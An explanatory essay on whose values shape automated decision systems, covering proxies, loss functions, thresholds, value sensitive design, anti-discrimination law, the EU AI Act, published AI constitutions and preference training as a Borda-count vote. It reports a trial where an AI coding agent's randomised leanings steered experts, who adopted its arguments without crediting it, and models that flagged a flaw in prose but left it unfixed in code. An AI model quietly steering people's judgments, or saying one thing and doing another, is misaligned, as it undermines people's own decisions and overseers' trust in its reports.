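# Whose values count as right in algorithm design, and how majority norms decide who is served

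## How values enter an automated system

Automated decision systems are computer programs that score people, rank them or answer their questions. A hospital may use one to pick patients for extra care, a welfare office to select claims for checking, and a child-protection hotline to judge which calls need an investigator. Chatbots are included because their makers decide which answers count as good. Developers now build most of these systems with machine learning. They supply many past examples and a measure of success instead of writing out the rules, and a training procedure finds the rule that does best by that measure.

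People with technical jobs make most of the choices about which examples an automated system learns from and how its performance is measured. These choices determine whose needs the system meets. *Affected people* are those a system serves or makes decisions about, as distinct from those who build, buy or operate it. They seldom take part in these choices.

A *majority norm* is a standard of what is normal, needed or acceptable that fits most people in a population and that an institution applies to all of them. An *outlier* is a person whose needs or behaviour are far from the average, whether or not they belong to a recognised group. In *Fairness and Machine Learning*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2022) describe statistical decision-making as a leap of faith in which institutions look for patterns that fit the aggregate, then treat each individual as though they will follow them. That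 assumption tends to harm outliers most and people near the average least.

### From a goal to a target

To train a system to help protect children who are in danger, developers must first translate that goal into a *target variable*, the measurable outcome that the system will predict. Nobody can measure danger directly, so they use a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for it. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) gives an example from child-welfare hotlines. Workers there want to know a child's risk of harm, but the usable outcome is whether someone refers the same child again within six months. The *label* is the value of the target variable for one example, here a yes or no for each child in the old records. A second referral depends on who is watching a family as well as on what happens inside it, so the proxy already reflects some of the watchers'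 habits.

The most influential legal work on this step, *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2016), argues that discrimination can enter a system through the definition of its target without anyone intending it. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018), a study for the Council of Europe, explains the argument in detail. A spam filter's target is easy to define because people roughly agree on what spam is. There is no such agreement on what makes a good employee, so a company that wants software to find them might choose those who sell the most or those who are never late. If poorer people live further from the centre and depend on unreliable transport, choosing punctuality puts them at a disadvantage, even where they outperform their colleagues at everything else. It also disadvantages immigrants if they are poorer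 on average. This can happen even if the system predicts lateness perfectly. A widely used American health algorithm had a similar gap between measure and purpose, because it used patients' costs as a proxy for their needs.

Choosing the target usually falls to data scientists. Lecture slides from 2016, *Fairness in Machine Learning (or Fairness by Design)*, say that the proper target is often not obvious and that defining it is the data miner's job. Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, observed data scientists at work and found that they reached their targets through judgment and negotiation over what the organisation wanted. For *Measurement as Bricolage* (2025), researchers interviewed fifteen data scientists in education and healthcare and identified five criteria that a target had to meet, only one of which was validity, or whether the target captures what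 the system is for. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) recommends that the people concerned discuss goals and risks before anyone looks at data, which would at least make the negotiation visible to others.

People produce the labels that an automated system learns from, whether they are officials who made decisions years ago or paid raters. Zuiderveen Borgesius describes how a British medical school in the 1980s built a program to sort applications based on its own past admissions. The program reproduced the earlier selectors' bias against women and people with an immigrant background. Paid raters supply the labels in *preference training*, which adjusts a language model (a program that generates text) towards the answers that human raters prefer when shown alternatives. This makes it a loose form of voting.

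Ratings of a system's output depend on who the raters are. *DSArena* (2026) compares the preferences of human voters with those of language models on 500 pairs of reports by AI data-analysis agents. Human voters picked the report with more generated files 64.9% of the time, compared with an average of 71.7% for the AI judges. The closest AI judge's ranking of the twelve agents had a correlation of 0.64 with the human ranking, where 1 would mean the same order. A developer who replaces human raters with an AI judge to save money therefore also changes what counts as better, perhaps without noticing.

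### One crossing, four green times

Once the target and labels are set, training still needs a *loss function*, the formula for how bad each error is, whose total training makes as small as possible. According to Fish and Stark (2021), in *Reflexive Design for Fairness and Other Human Values in Formal Models*, practitioners typically take a generic model that resembles their problem and fit it with a metric such as accuracy. The data scientist therefore makes this choice, often by habit.

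A pedestrian crossing shows why the choice of values matters. Suppose a town knows exactly how long each of 100 people needs to cross. Ninety-five need 10 seconds and five need 30, but the signal can have only one green time.

| What the rule makes as small as possible | Green time | The 95 | The five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total squared error | 11 seconds | 1 second to spare | 19 seconds short |
| Total absolute error | 10 seconds | exactly enough | 20 seconds short |
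| The largest single error | 20 seconds | 10 seconds to spare | 10 seconds short |
| Only the seconds people lack | 30 seconds | 20 seconds to spare | exactly enough |

When 95 people need 10 seconds and five need 30, the best single time depends on how error is measured. Minimising squared error gives the average, (95 × 10 + 5 × 30) ÷ 100 = 11 seconds, which suits nobody exactly. Minimising absolute error gives the median, 10 seconds, because each extra second up to 30 adds a second of error for 95 people and removes one for only five. Minimising the largest error gives 20 seconds, halfway between the two needs. If spare seconds do not count as errors, any time of 30 seconds or more gives zero error, and 30 is the shortest of these.

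More data about the same people would not help the town choose among these rules, because it already knows to the second how long each person needs to cross. It still has to decide what counts as an error and how to combine different people's errors. Other facts would help, such as how often drivers hit someone stranded in the road or how long the traffic queue grows, but somebody would still have to weigh injuries against delays.

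*Value weighting* is the relative importance a system gives to different outcomes, errors or people. Suppose 95 people need a green light of 10 seconds, 5 need 30 seconds, and one missing second counts as much as *w* spare seconds. Between 10 and 30 seconds, lengthening the green by a second adds 95 spare seconds and removes 5 missing ones, which count as 5*w*. The best time is therefore 10 seconds if *w* is below 19 and 30 seconds if it is above 19. At exactly 19, every time from 10 to 30 seconds is equally good. Ordinary absolute error sets *w* to 1, so a designer who uses it without thinking about weights has still set one. A rule that adds up errors also puts a group at a disadvantage for being small, because the weight needed to change the result rises as the group shrinks. If only one person in 100 needed 30 seconds, a missing second would have to count more than 99 times as much as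 a spare one for 30 seconds to be the best time.

Having the number on paper has some benefit. Barocas (2019) points out in *How Machines Learn to Discriminate* that formalising a problem can make explicit the beliefs, values and goals behind it. A town council can argue about whether 19 is too high more easily than it can argue with an engineer's sense of what is reasonable.

### Where to draw the line

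Many systems produce a score without specifying what to do with it. The *threshold* is the score above which the system, or the person using it, acts. Suppose the score is an accurate probability that a patient is ill, and that only wrong decisions do harm. If missing an illness is as bad as a false alarm, the doctor should act above 50%. If missing it is nine times as bad, the threshold falls to 1 ÷ (1 + 9), or 10%. The organisation that uses the system often sets the threshold.

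Kraemer, van Overveld and Peterson (2011) used thresholds in medical imaging to argue that some algorithms are essentially value-laden, meaning that designers with different value judgments would, all else being equal, have a rational reason to build them differently. Software can estimate the volume of blood in a heart by counting the pixels in a scan that are brighter than a cut-off. A higher cut-off gives a smaller volume. Noise blurs the border between blood and muscle, and no first principle determines the correct cut-off, so engineers choose one that seems reasonable. Their choice can change the diagnosis of a borderline patient. Sorting words alphabetically is not value-laden, since only one output is correct. Classifying cells as diseased or healthy is value-laden because a doctor treating a patient will usually prefer false alarms to missed disease, while a scientist gathering statistics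 may well want the opposite from the same program.

Kraemer and colleagues argue that engineers cannot eliminate the errors because measurements are noisy. They add that developers reuse such code as finished components, with specifications that omit which error the original developer preferred to risk. They recommend letting users choose where possible, for instance with a switch, and otherwise making the assumption visible. This works well for a doctor or a scientist, but the patient, who suffers the consequences of the error, is not the user and does not get to choose.

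Zuiderveen Borgesius observes that an organisation adopting an AI system rarely makes all the relevant decisions itself, and that some effects of earlier choices appear only once the system is running. Regulators can limit these choices, but developers sometimes assume limits that do not exist. American enforcement guidelines include a rule of thumb that a hiring procedure deserves scrutiny if one group's selection rate is below four-fifths of the highest group's. Raghavan and Kim (2026) object that some developers use this ratio to ensure compliance, even though it has never been a legal rule, courts have generally rejected it as a decisive test, and it is statistically crude.

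Values also enter a system without designers choosing them. Friedman and Nissenbaum (1996), in an early paper that gave the field much of its vocabulary, sorted bias in computer systems by its origin. *Pre-existing bias* comes from institutions, practices and attitudes that predate the system. *Technical bias* comes from technical limits, or from the way designers simplify human matters so that a computer can process them. *Emergent bias* appears in use, when the population or its values change, or when the system's users differ from those its designers had in mind. The crossing could have all three. Engineers may have timed only commuters because they assume that most pedestrians are commuters. The signal may be able to store only one green time. A setting that suited a street of young families will stop suiting it as the residents grow old. Because bias can emerge in use, approving a design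 once is not enough, however carefully it is done.

### When an AI model makes the choice

Analysts now ask AI models to write their predictive code, so a model may end up making some of these choices, such as picking the target. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says in its research summary *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) that people usually assume experts still decide what to measure. *Who’s Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin), the paper behind that summary, reports a randomised trial that tested this assumption. Fifty specialists in causal inference, the statistics of cause and effect, analysed data with an AI coding agent and recommended whether a programme should continue. Coin flips determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour at each decision. One decision was whether to judge a farm advisory scheme by crop yield per hectare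 or by yield for the money spent (Turner, *AI advice and expert judgment*, 2026).

On the analytical decisions, the specialists chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments and only 15% mentioned the agent. These results suggest that an expert's signature on a choice of target is weak evidence that the choice reflects the expert's values. They don't show that the specialists made mistakes, since both options were defensible. The trial was small and the farming cooperative was fictional, but the effect is too large to attribute to chance.

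Zhang and Coston studied what AI models choose without guidance, using a problem found in child welfare hotline data. When investigators visit a child and the visit helps, no second referral follows. A system trained on such records will score similar children as low-risk, although hotline staff need to know how much risk those children would face without a visit. One standard fix is to train only on cases that received no visit, which works if the records capture everything that influenced both the decision to visit and the outcome. The researchers gave 11 models versions of the problem from child welfare, healthcare and employment, and collected 9,240 responses.

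Without guidance, the six older models never made the repair in child welfare or healthcare, and made it in 20% of employment responses. Five newer models made it in 23% of child-welfare responses, 2% of healthcare responses and 78% of employment responses. In 57% of their child-welfare responses, the newer models acknowledged the problem in their explanations but did not fix it in the code. When given a plain description of how the decisions affect outcomes and how staff would use the predictions, they made the repair almost 100% of the time. The newer models were therefore capable of the repair but needed a statement of purpose to make it reliably. Someone still has to write that statement, and a correct repair would not show whether re-referral was a good proxy for harm.

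### Correct values and authorised values

The "right values" for a system can mean values that are morally correct or values chosen by someone entitled to impose them on everyone else. Perhaps justice requires the light at a crossing to stay green for 30 seconds, whatever anyone in the town thinks. If the council votes for 10 and an engineer quietly programs 30, the engineer may be imposing a correct value without authority, while the council may have followed a fair procedure to a bad answer. Even a moral philosopher who is the best judge of the timing might have no more right than any other resident to set it. The book by Barocas and colleagues reflects this distinction by asking what makes automated decision-making legitimate at all before it turns to discrimination.

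There are four answers to who should choose a system's values. The first is that designers and institutions should decide, provided that others can hold them to account. The second is to count everyone's preferences and combine them with an *aggregation rule*, a procedure such as voting or averaging that turns many people's judgments into one. The third is to follow the *worst-group rule*, which means choosing the design whose worst-served group fares best, rather than the design with the best average result. The fourth is that one system should not settle the question for everyone, and that different people or communities should be able to have different systems or settings.

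## The view that accountable designers and institutions should decide

Someone has to choose a system's values before it can run, even if only by keeping the default settings. Supporters of this view conclude that the choice should go to people who are competent to make it and accountable for it.

In *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason*, Reuben Binns (2018) uses a two-part definition of accountability. Whoever makes a decision must justify it to someone else, and may face a sanction if that other party finds the justification inadequate. A town council that sets the green light to 10 seconds meets both conditions, because residents can demand reasons at a meeting, vote the councillors out or take them to court. Nobody can hold a crowd accountable in this way. For example, the paid raters whose preferences train a chatbot give no reasons that a user could challenge, and no election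 can remove them. If their combined ratings lead to bad results for deaf users, those users can complain only to the company that hired the raters.

Letting accountable institutions decide can also help small minorities. If everyone at the crossing votes for their own needs, the five who need 30 seconds will lose every time. They may still win in court, because a judge can overrule a majority and doesn't have to count how many people support a claim.

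Another argument for this view is that designers and institutions have expertise. An engineer knows how noisy a measurement is, and a social worker may know why neighbours keep reporting the same family. How much this justifies depends on the task. In *The Authority of "Fair" in Machine Learning*, Skirpan and Gorelick (2017) distinguish tasks with an objective almost everyone shares, such as finding tumours on scans, from tasks with a disputed one, such as predicting which convicted people will offend again. They argue that anyone who picks a definition of fairness invokes an authority, which may be more or less legitimate, and they object that any engineer with a data set can currently pick one without allowing for disagreement. On this reasoning, expertise would justify leaving the tumour detector to specialists but not the reoffending score. However, someone still has to set the tumour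 detector's threshold, so even that task is less simple than they suggest.

### Professional duty and value sensitive design

One version of this view relies on the engineer's conscience. A bridge designer owes care to both the client and everyone who drives over the bridge, and the same duty could cover the people a program scores. But a conscientious engineer may know very little about the lives of people who walk slowly.

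*Value sensitive design* is a method for identifying the values of the people a technology affects and designing to support them. Batya Friedman, who with Nissenbaum sorted bias in computer systems by its origin, began developing it with Peter Kahn at the University of Washington in the late 1980s and early 1990s. A design team moves back and forth between three kinds of investigation. In the conceptual investigation, the team works out whom the technology affects, what those people value and where their values might conflict. It has to consider both *direct stakeholders*, who operate the system, and *indirect stakeholders*, who are affected by it without using it. At a child-protection hotline, the staff who read the risk score are direct stakeholders and the families are indirect ones. In the empirical investigation, the team uses interviews, observation and measurement to learn what these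 people need and do. In the technical investigation, it studies how existing technology helps or hinders the values it has found, and designs technology that supports them better.

For the crossing, a team might list drivers and people with walking frames, time and interview people in both groups, and then find that a sensor could extend the green light only while someone was still on the road. The method's greatest strength is probably that a better design sometimes removes a conflict that would otherwise force the town to weigh one group against another.

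When the conflict remains, value sensitive design does not specify whose values should win. Its practitioners have a technique, *value dams and flows*, that partly addresses this. They discard every option to which even a small share of stakeholders strongly object (the dams), then favour the remaining options that many people like (the flows). This can protect a small group much better than a vote. The five slow walkers would object strongly to 10 seconds, and the town would have to drop it. But if a few bus drivers objected just as strongly to 30 seconds, the town would have to drop that too, and it might settle on 20 seconds, which is still too short for the five. The team also has to decide how small a share can block an option. A cut-off of 5% would give no veto to one person in a hundred.

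Noëmi Manders-Huits argues that value sensitive design defines values so loosely, as whatever people consider important in life, that it risks confusing stakeholders' preferences with moral values. For example, the residents of a street may consider it important to keep out a home for disabled adults. Christopher Le Dantec and colleagues object to starting from a ready-made list of values, because designers may then overlook values that matter in the case at hand. In *Value Sensitive Design* (2019), Friedman and David Hendry write that the approach has come to commit itself to at least human well-being, justice and dignity. Those commitments would probably rule out the residents' veto, but they don't determine whether the slow walkers' safety matters more than the bus passengers' time. The design team ends up deciding that, and its members usually work for whoever is building or buying the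 system.

IEEE 7000, a standard that the engineering association IEEE published in 2021 after five years of work, turns similar ideas into a procedure. A team describes how people will use the system and whom it will affect. It then looks for likely effects from several ethical perspectives: harms and benefits, effects on people's character, duties, and considerations specific to the local culture. It groups these effects by the value they concern, ranks the groups, and derives technical or organisational requirements from them, so that each requirement can be traced to a value. A pedestrian with access to the records could find the step at which the team ranked traffic flow above safety.

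Value-based Engineering, a method for applying the standard, adds ten principles, including that leaders personally endorse the values and that an organisation be willing to give up an investment if it cannot resolve the ethical concerns. The city of Vienna announced in October 2024 that it would use the method to improve its online portal for residents. But the organisation that wants the system still ranks the values, and it follows the standard by choice. An outsider who thinks the ranking is wrong has good material for a complaint but cannot threaten a sanction, so the arrangement meets only half of Binns's definition.

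### Public bodies and public reason

Public bodies do face sanctions from voters and courts. Binns mainly addresses a harder question, which is what should count as an adequate justification. Suppose a bank refuses someone a loan because of an automated score. The bank explains how the system works and why it considers the result accurate and fair, but the applicant replies that it isn't fair. If the bank's own standards settle the dispute, accountability is empty, because the bank will always pass. But the bank could hardly run any system if the applicant's standards settled it, since some applicant will always object.

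Binns's answer is *public reason*, the principle from political philosophy that those who impose common rules must be able to justify them by reasons that all reasonable people could accept, whatever their religion or moral outlook. An organisation would have to defend its system by standards of evidence and fairness that pass this test, and the applicant could reject the decision only on grounds that also pass it.

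This principle rules out many justifications. A council could not defend a 10-second light on the ground that people who walk slowly matter less, and a religious group could not demand that a hospital's risk score follow its doctrine. It still allows several answers, though. Any reasonable person can accept as reasons that long queues delay ambulances and that people should be able to cross a road without fear, but these reasons support different green times. Someone with a severe intellectual disability may also need a representative to ask for reasons and assess them, and the principle alone doesn't determine who that should be.

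A supporter can reply that public reason only has to narrow the options to acceptable ones, after which an elected or appointed body may choose among them. This works if the body actually chooses, but Deirdre Mulligan and Kenneth Bamberger (2019) argue in *Procurement as Policy* that American agencies often don't. Agencies buy machine-learning systems through ordinary procurement and leave design decisions to the vendor. Those decisions cover goals, acceptable risks and how much certainty is enough, and they replace discretion that officials used to exercise. Mulligan and Bamberger therefore regard them as policy, made without public participation or a record of reasons.

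Mulligan and Bamberger draw their remedy from administrative law. American courts can strike down an agency's action as arbitrary and capricious, which roughly means that the agency cannot show the reasoning behind it. They argue that adopting a vendor's policy choices without such reasoning fails this test. They want agencies to bring in their own technical expertise, make the political choices visible to the public, and use systems designed to let people contest those choices. This is feasible for a government with enough money and skilled staff. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, for example, commissioned its own child-welfare screening tool from university researchers, but a small town's welfare office would probably have to take what vendors offer.

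### What anti-discrimination law settles

Legislatures have made some of the choices for everyone. European law forbids direct discrimination, which is treating people worse because of a protected characteristic such as ethnic origin. It also forbids indirect discrimination, in which a rule looks neutral but disproportionately harms people with such a characteristic. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2020) explains in *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* that intent is irrelevant to indirect discrimination. A company whose software rejects a disproportionate number of applicants from one ethnic group therefore breaks the law even if it meant no harm, unless it can show an objective justification. To do so, it must have a legitimate aim and use means proportionate to that aim.

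That defence depends on all the circumstances, so it is often unclear in advance whether a system is lawful. Zuiderveen Borgesius adds that victims may never learn they have a case. For example, if a bank's website turns a woman down, she cannot see how many other women it has turned down.

The law thus forbids designers from acting on some reasons and requires them to justify some results, but it rarely sets a target or a weight. A court might find that a 10-second light discriminates against disabled pedestrians without deciding whether it should last 20 seconds or 30.

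Its coverage also has gaps. *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law* (Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2022) describes the four main EU directives, which use closed lists of characteristics and apply in particular areas of life. The directive that covers disability applies only to employment. A disabled person can rely on it if an automated system rejects them for a job. If a similar system refuses them a loan, none of the four directives protects them on grounds of disability, and they have to look elsewhere, for instance to national law. The European Convention on Human Rights has a longer list that ends with "other status", but the European Court of Human Rights reads those words in line with the listed examples, so they do not cover every distinction.

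Some people are treated badly even though they belong to no protected group. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius report that some Dutch insurers charged more for car insurance if a customer's apartment number included a letter, such as 4A, presumably because past data linked such addresses with accidents. They also imagine an electricity company that finds that 5% of the people who drive a certain car, live in a certain postcode and were born from 1981 to 1987 disappear with unpaid debts averaging €1,000. The company demands a €1,000 deposit from everyone in this group and €100 from everyone else. They assume the group has the same ethnic mix and proportion of women as the whole country, so nobody can claim indirect discrimination on those grounds. For every 100 members, the company expects to lose €5,000 and collects €100,000 in deposits, including €95,000 from people who would not default.

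A law with an open list would at least let these customers ask for a justification. Article 20 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights states that everyone is equal before the law and mentions no characteristics, so in theory it covers a distinction by type of car as much as one by ethnicity. It binds EU institutions and national authorities that apply EU law. If legislators extended such a rule to companies, the choice of values would move from the companies to the courts. Judges would have to decide which of countless distinctions were unfair, and insurers, whose business consists largely of drawing distinctions, would find it hard to predict the rulings.

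### The EU AI Act in late 2026

The EU's AI Act intervenes earlier, in how developers build a system. Most of its duties apply to high-risk uses, which include hiring, exam scoring and credit scoring, according to the European Commission's official overview, *AI Act*. Some of these duties bear closely on the choice of values. Under the text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, developers must have procedures that cover their design choices and their assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure. A developer who used medical costs as a measure of medical need would have to address that assumption. Developers must also examine their data for bias and test the system against metrics and thresholds they set beforehand.

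They must then reduce risks until the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable". The provision does not specify who judges this, or how to weigh a large harm to five people against a small harm to 95. In practice the developer will probably make the judgment and defend it in technical documentation, which goes to the authorities, not to the people the system affects.

The European Commission's *Article 27* page sets out a separate duty for public bodies. Before first using most kinds of high-risk system, a public body must assess the likely effect on fundamental rights. The assessment must identify the groups the system may affect, the specific risks to them, and the arrangements for human oversight and complaints. The body must then notify the regulator of the results. The same duty covers private providers of public services and some uses in credit and insurance. This partly answers Mulligan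 and Bamberger, since an agency could no longer install a purchased system without considering whom it might harm. In similar cases, however, the agency may rely on the vendor's existing assessment, which could again leave the judgment to the vendor. The assessment also does not have to include the views of the people affected.

These high-risk duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation of 8 July 2026, amended the Act and postponed them. The rules for uses such as hiring and credit scoring will apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). One reason for the delay is that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard for high-risk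 systems, on quality management, and were still working on the rest. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and the changes largely cosmetic, and concludes that the EU has only given itself more time.

The law presumes that a developer who follows the standards complies with the corresponding requirements. The technical committees that write them may therefore decide much of what counts as an acceptable risk in practice. Their members have expertise, but voters cannot remove them.

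The amendments do make it easier to look for harm to minorities. An organisation will struggle to check whether its system disadvantages disabled people if it doesn't know who is disabled, and EU data protection law generally forbids the use of health data. The original Act made an exception for developers of high-risk systems who needed such data to detect and correct bias. The European Parliament and Council extended this exception, under the same strict conditions, to organisations that use high-risk systems and to developers and users of other AI systems. The extension allows them to look for bias but doesn't require it.

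Since February 2025 the Act has banned social scoring, in which a system rates people over time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics. The ban protects people regardless of group membership. It covers scores that lead to unjustified or disproportionate treatment, or to bad treatment in a context unrelated to the one the data came from. It probably would not have stopped the Dutch insurers, because a customer would have had to persuade a court that an apartment number is a personal characteristic and that the premium rested on a social score.

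### Companies that publish their values

AI companies make most of the choices about their chatbots, and some have written theirs down. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) describe the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends its Claude models to have. The listed authors include "several Claude models". Mor, Abend and colleagues, in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, point out that the document's primary audience is Claude itself.

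According to Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, Anthropic uses the constitution directly in training to produce artificial examples and to rank responses, a task that human raters do in preference training. The technology news site The Decoder reports that the company consulted experts in law, philosophy, theology and psychology, and also asked earlier Claude models for input. Anthropic chose these advisers and kept the final decision.

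OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, writes its own comparable document, the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes it as the company's formal framework for model behaviour, and says it exists partly because OpenAI hopes more people will understand AI and help shape it. An earlier announcement, *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, describes a revision that drew on feedback, alignment research and experience with models in use. The company had also run pilot studies with around 1,000 people and wanted to consider much broader public input in future.

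Publishing values has advantages over leaving them implicit in thousands of ratings, because outsiders can read the text, criticise it and compare it with what the model does. But publishing values does not give anyone the authority to set them. The engineer who overrides the council's vote on the crossing would not gain that authority by posting the reasons online.

Companies can reasonably reply that a chatbot is their product, that they have to give it some values, and that they may decide how it behaves within the law, much as a newspaper's editor decides what to print. Customers who dislike the result can go elsewhere. The strength of this reply depends on whether they really can. Someone who pays for a chatbot at home can switch to a competitor in minutes, but a benefit claimant cannot if the welfare office answers enquiries with the same model, and neither can an employee whose firm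 has chosen it for everyone.

Skirpan and Gorelick propose a stricter condition. They argue that a system can be fair only if its makers justify their idea of fairness for the context where they use it, and give affected people a way to accept or reject it. The two companies have partly met the first requirement, although a general document cannot justify every use a business or public office makes of a model. They have done less to meet the second, since expert advice and pilot studies let some people comment but don't give the claimant a way to refuse.

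## The view that everyone's preferences should be counted

Supporters of counting everyone's preferences object that a company that consults experts and then writes its own rules has still decided for everyone. People disagree about values, they argue, and expertise doesn't settle the disagreement. If an engineer decides how to weigh a pedestrian's need for more crossing time against a queue of cars, one person's values override everyone else's. When everyone's preferences count equally, the people who lose at least know that nobody's opinion had more weight than theirs.

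Counting everyone's preferences may also produce better answers. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, point out that ethicists have debated moral principles for centuries without agreeing, and propose to aggregate ordinary people's opinions instead. They cite an argument by Vincent Conitzer and colleagues that individuals' idiosyncratic moral mistakes may cancel out when many opinions are combined. This works for mistakes that differ from person to person, but if most people share a mistake, such as assuming that anyone with slurred speech is drunk, asking more people only gives a more precise measure of the mistaken view.

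Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) argue in *The Moral Machine experiment* that neither engineers nor ethicists should decide alone how self-driving cars behave in a crash, because even a solution that every ethicist accepted would be useless if the public refused to use the cars.

### Voting on car crashes

The Moral Machine was a website that asked visitors what a self-driving car with failed brakes should do. In one dilemma, the car could stay on course and kill three elderly pedestrians, or swerve and kill its passengers, a man, a woman and a boy. The dilemmas varied nine factors, including the number of people, their age, sex, fitness and social status, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. Awad and colleagues collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

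Visitors most strongly preferred to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Other things being equal, they were 49 percentage points more likely to spare young characters than old ones. They also had weaker preferences for sparing fit people over less fit ones and high-status people over low-status ones. Countries fell into three broad clusters, and the preference for the young was much weaker in the one that included Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia. A worldwide count and a national one could therefore lead to cars being programmed differently, so someone has to decide whose votes to combine before counting them.

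Noothigattu and colleagues turned these answers into a decision procedure, using 18.25 million comparisons by 1.3 million people. For each voter, they estimated how much weight the voter gave to each of 23 features of an outcome, such as the number of girls or doctors who would die. They then averaged these weights over all voters. A car in a dilemma would use the average weights to score each option and choose the one with the highest score, since it could not run a million separate models in a split second. Voters whose answers follow a clear pattern get larger estimated weights than those whose answers look erratic, so the average doesn't count everyone quite equally.

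To test this shortcut, the researchers compared its choices with those of a slower calculation using each voter's individual model. The two agreed in 98.2% of dilemmas with two options and 95.1% of those with ten. Averaging therefore loses little, but the individual models may still be wrong, since each voter had made only about 14 comparisons. In a simulation with made-up voters, even 30 comparisons per voter led to the correct winner only 84.3% of the time.

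### Who should get the kidney

In a kidney exchange, patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors. An algorithm looks for the set of swaps that allows the most transplants, and several sets may tie. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) used public judgments to break the ties.

They first asked 100 online workers which facts about a patient should count. Age was the most popular answer, with 80 responses in favour and 10 against. Another 289 workers then compared 28 pairs of fictional patients, who were 30 or 70 years old, drank rarely or heavily before their diagnosis, and either had no other major illness or had skin cancer in remission. The researchers converted the choices into scores with the *Bradley-Terry model*, in which the probability that a worker chooses patient A over patient B is *p*(A) ÷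 (*p*(A) + *p*(B)), where *p*(A) and *p*(B) are the patients' scores. The young, healthy patient who rarely drank got a score of 1, and the old, heavy-drinking patient with a history of cancer got 0.003.

These scores predict people's choices, not the worth of a life. Noothigattu and colleagues point out that if people choose a young patient over an old one with probability 0.9, that does not mean society values the young patient nine times as much. Freedman and colleagues avoided treating the scores as measures of worth by using them only to break ties, so that no favoured patient could displace two others. When they replaced the scores with nearly equal ones in the same order, their simulation results hardly changed.

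The simulated exchange matched about 61.7% of patients with or without the public's priorities, but with them it matched the most favoured type of patient nearly twice as often as the least favoured. Almost all of the change fell on patients who were hard to match because of their own or their donor's blood type, so the public's judgments had the most effect on people with the fewest alternatives. Freedman and colleagues do not recommend using these weights for real patients, and they want patients, donors and hospital staff to take part in any real version.

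### Preference training as an election

Preference training usually relies on the same formula. Each possible answer A has a *reward*, *r*(A), which is the logarithm of its Bradley-Terry score. Writing exp(*x*) for the number 2.718… raised to the power *x*, the formula becomes:

P(a rater prefers A to B) = exp(*r*(A)) ÷ (exp(*r*(A)) + exp(*r*(B)))

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, and a gap of 1 gives about 73%. Developers look for the rewards that make the raters' recorded choices as likely as possible. They then adjust the chatbot towards answers with high rewards, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

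The formula gives each answer a single reward that applies to everyone. According to Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, this treats raters as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around a shared truth. That is reasonable if raters disagree because some misread the answers. But if they disagree because they want different things, as people of different backgrounds often do, fitting the rewards combines their preferences as a vote would, whether or not the developer intended it.

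Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that ordinary preference training ranks answers by their *Borda count* when there is *hidden context*. Hidden context is anything that affects raters' choices but is missing from the training data, such as who each rater is. An answer's Borda count is the share of comparisons it wins, averaged over all the other answers. This is equivalent to a voting rule in which each voter gives an option one point for every option they rank below it.

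The proof assumes plenty of data, evenly sampled pairs, and a reward for each answer that can take any value. When the rewards fit the data as well as possible, the formula's predicted average win rate for each answer equals the actual one. The predicted rate rises with the reward, so the answer with the higher actual rate must have the higher reward. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues more generally that every method of learning from preferences contains a collective decision rule, so developers cannot avoid choosing one.

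### One hundred raters and a diet

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to lose weight. It can give direct advice, with a daily calorie limit, or a cautious answer that first asks about the person's health. Compared with the cautious answer, the direct advice gives 90 of 100 raters 1 unit of benefit each. The other 10 have had an eating disorder, and each loses 20 units. Every rater chooses the answer that is better for them.

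The direct advice wins 90% of the comparisons. The formula predicts this win rate when the reward for direct advice is higher than the reward for the other answer by ln(0.9 ÷ 0.1) = ln 9, or about 2.2. Training therefore steers the model towards direct advice, even though the advice does more harm than good, with an average effect of (90 × 1 − 10 × 20) ÷ 100 = −1.1 units.

No amount of data of this kind would reveal the mistake. If the ten lost only 1 unit each, the average effect would be +0.8 and direct advice would be the better answer, but every rater would make the same choices. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that it is not always possible to identify the answer with the highest average benefit from comparisons with hidden context. They give the example of a chatbot for college applicants. Most of its customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell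 Grant, an American aid programme for students with low incomes, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less often to everyone, including those who need it to afford college.

They also show that ordinary training works well when people's gains and losses vary around the average in much the same way for every answer, because the Borda count then ranks the answers in the same order as their average benefit. This condition may be roughly true of two ways to phrase a recipe, but it fails for the diet question because only one answer is dangerous to some readers.

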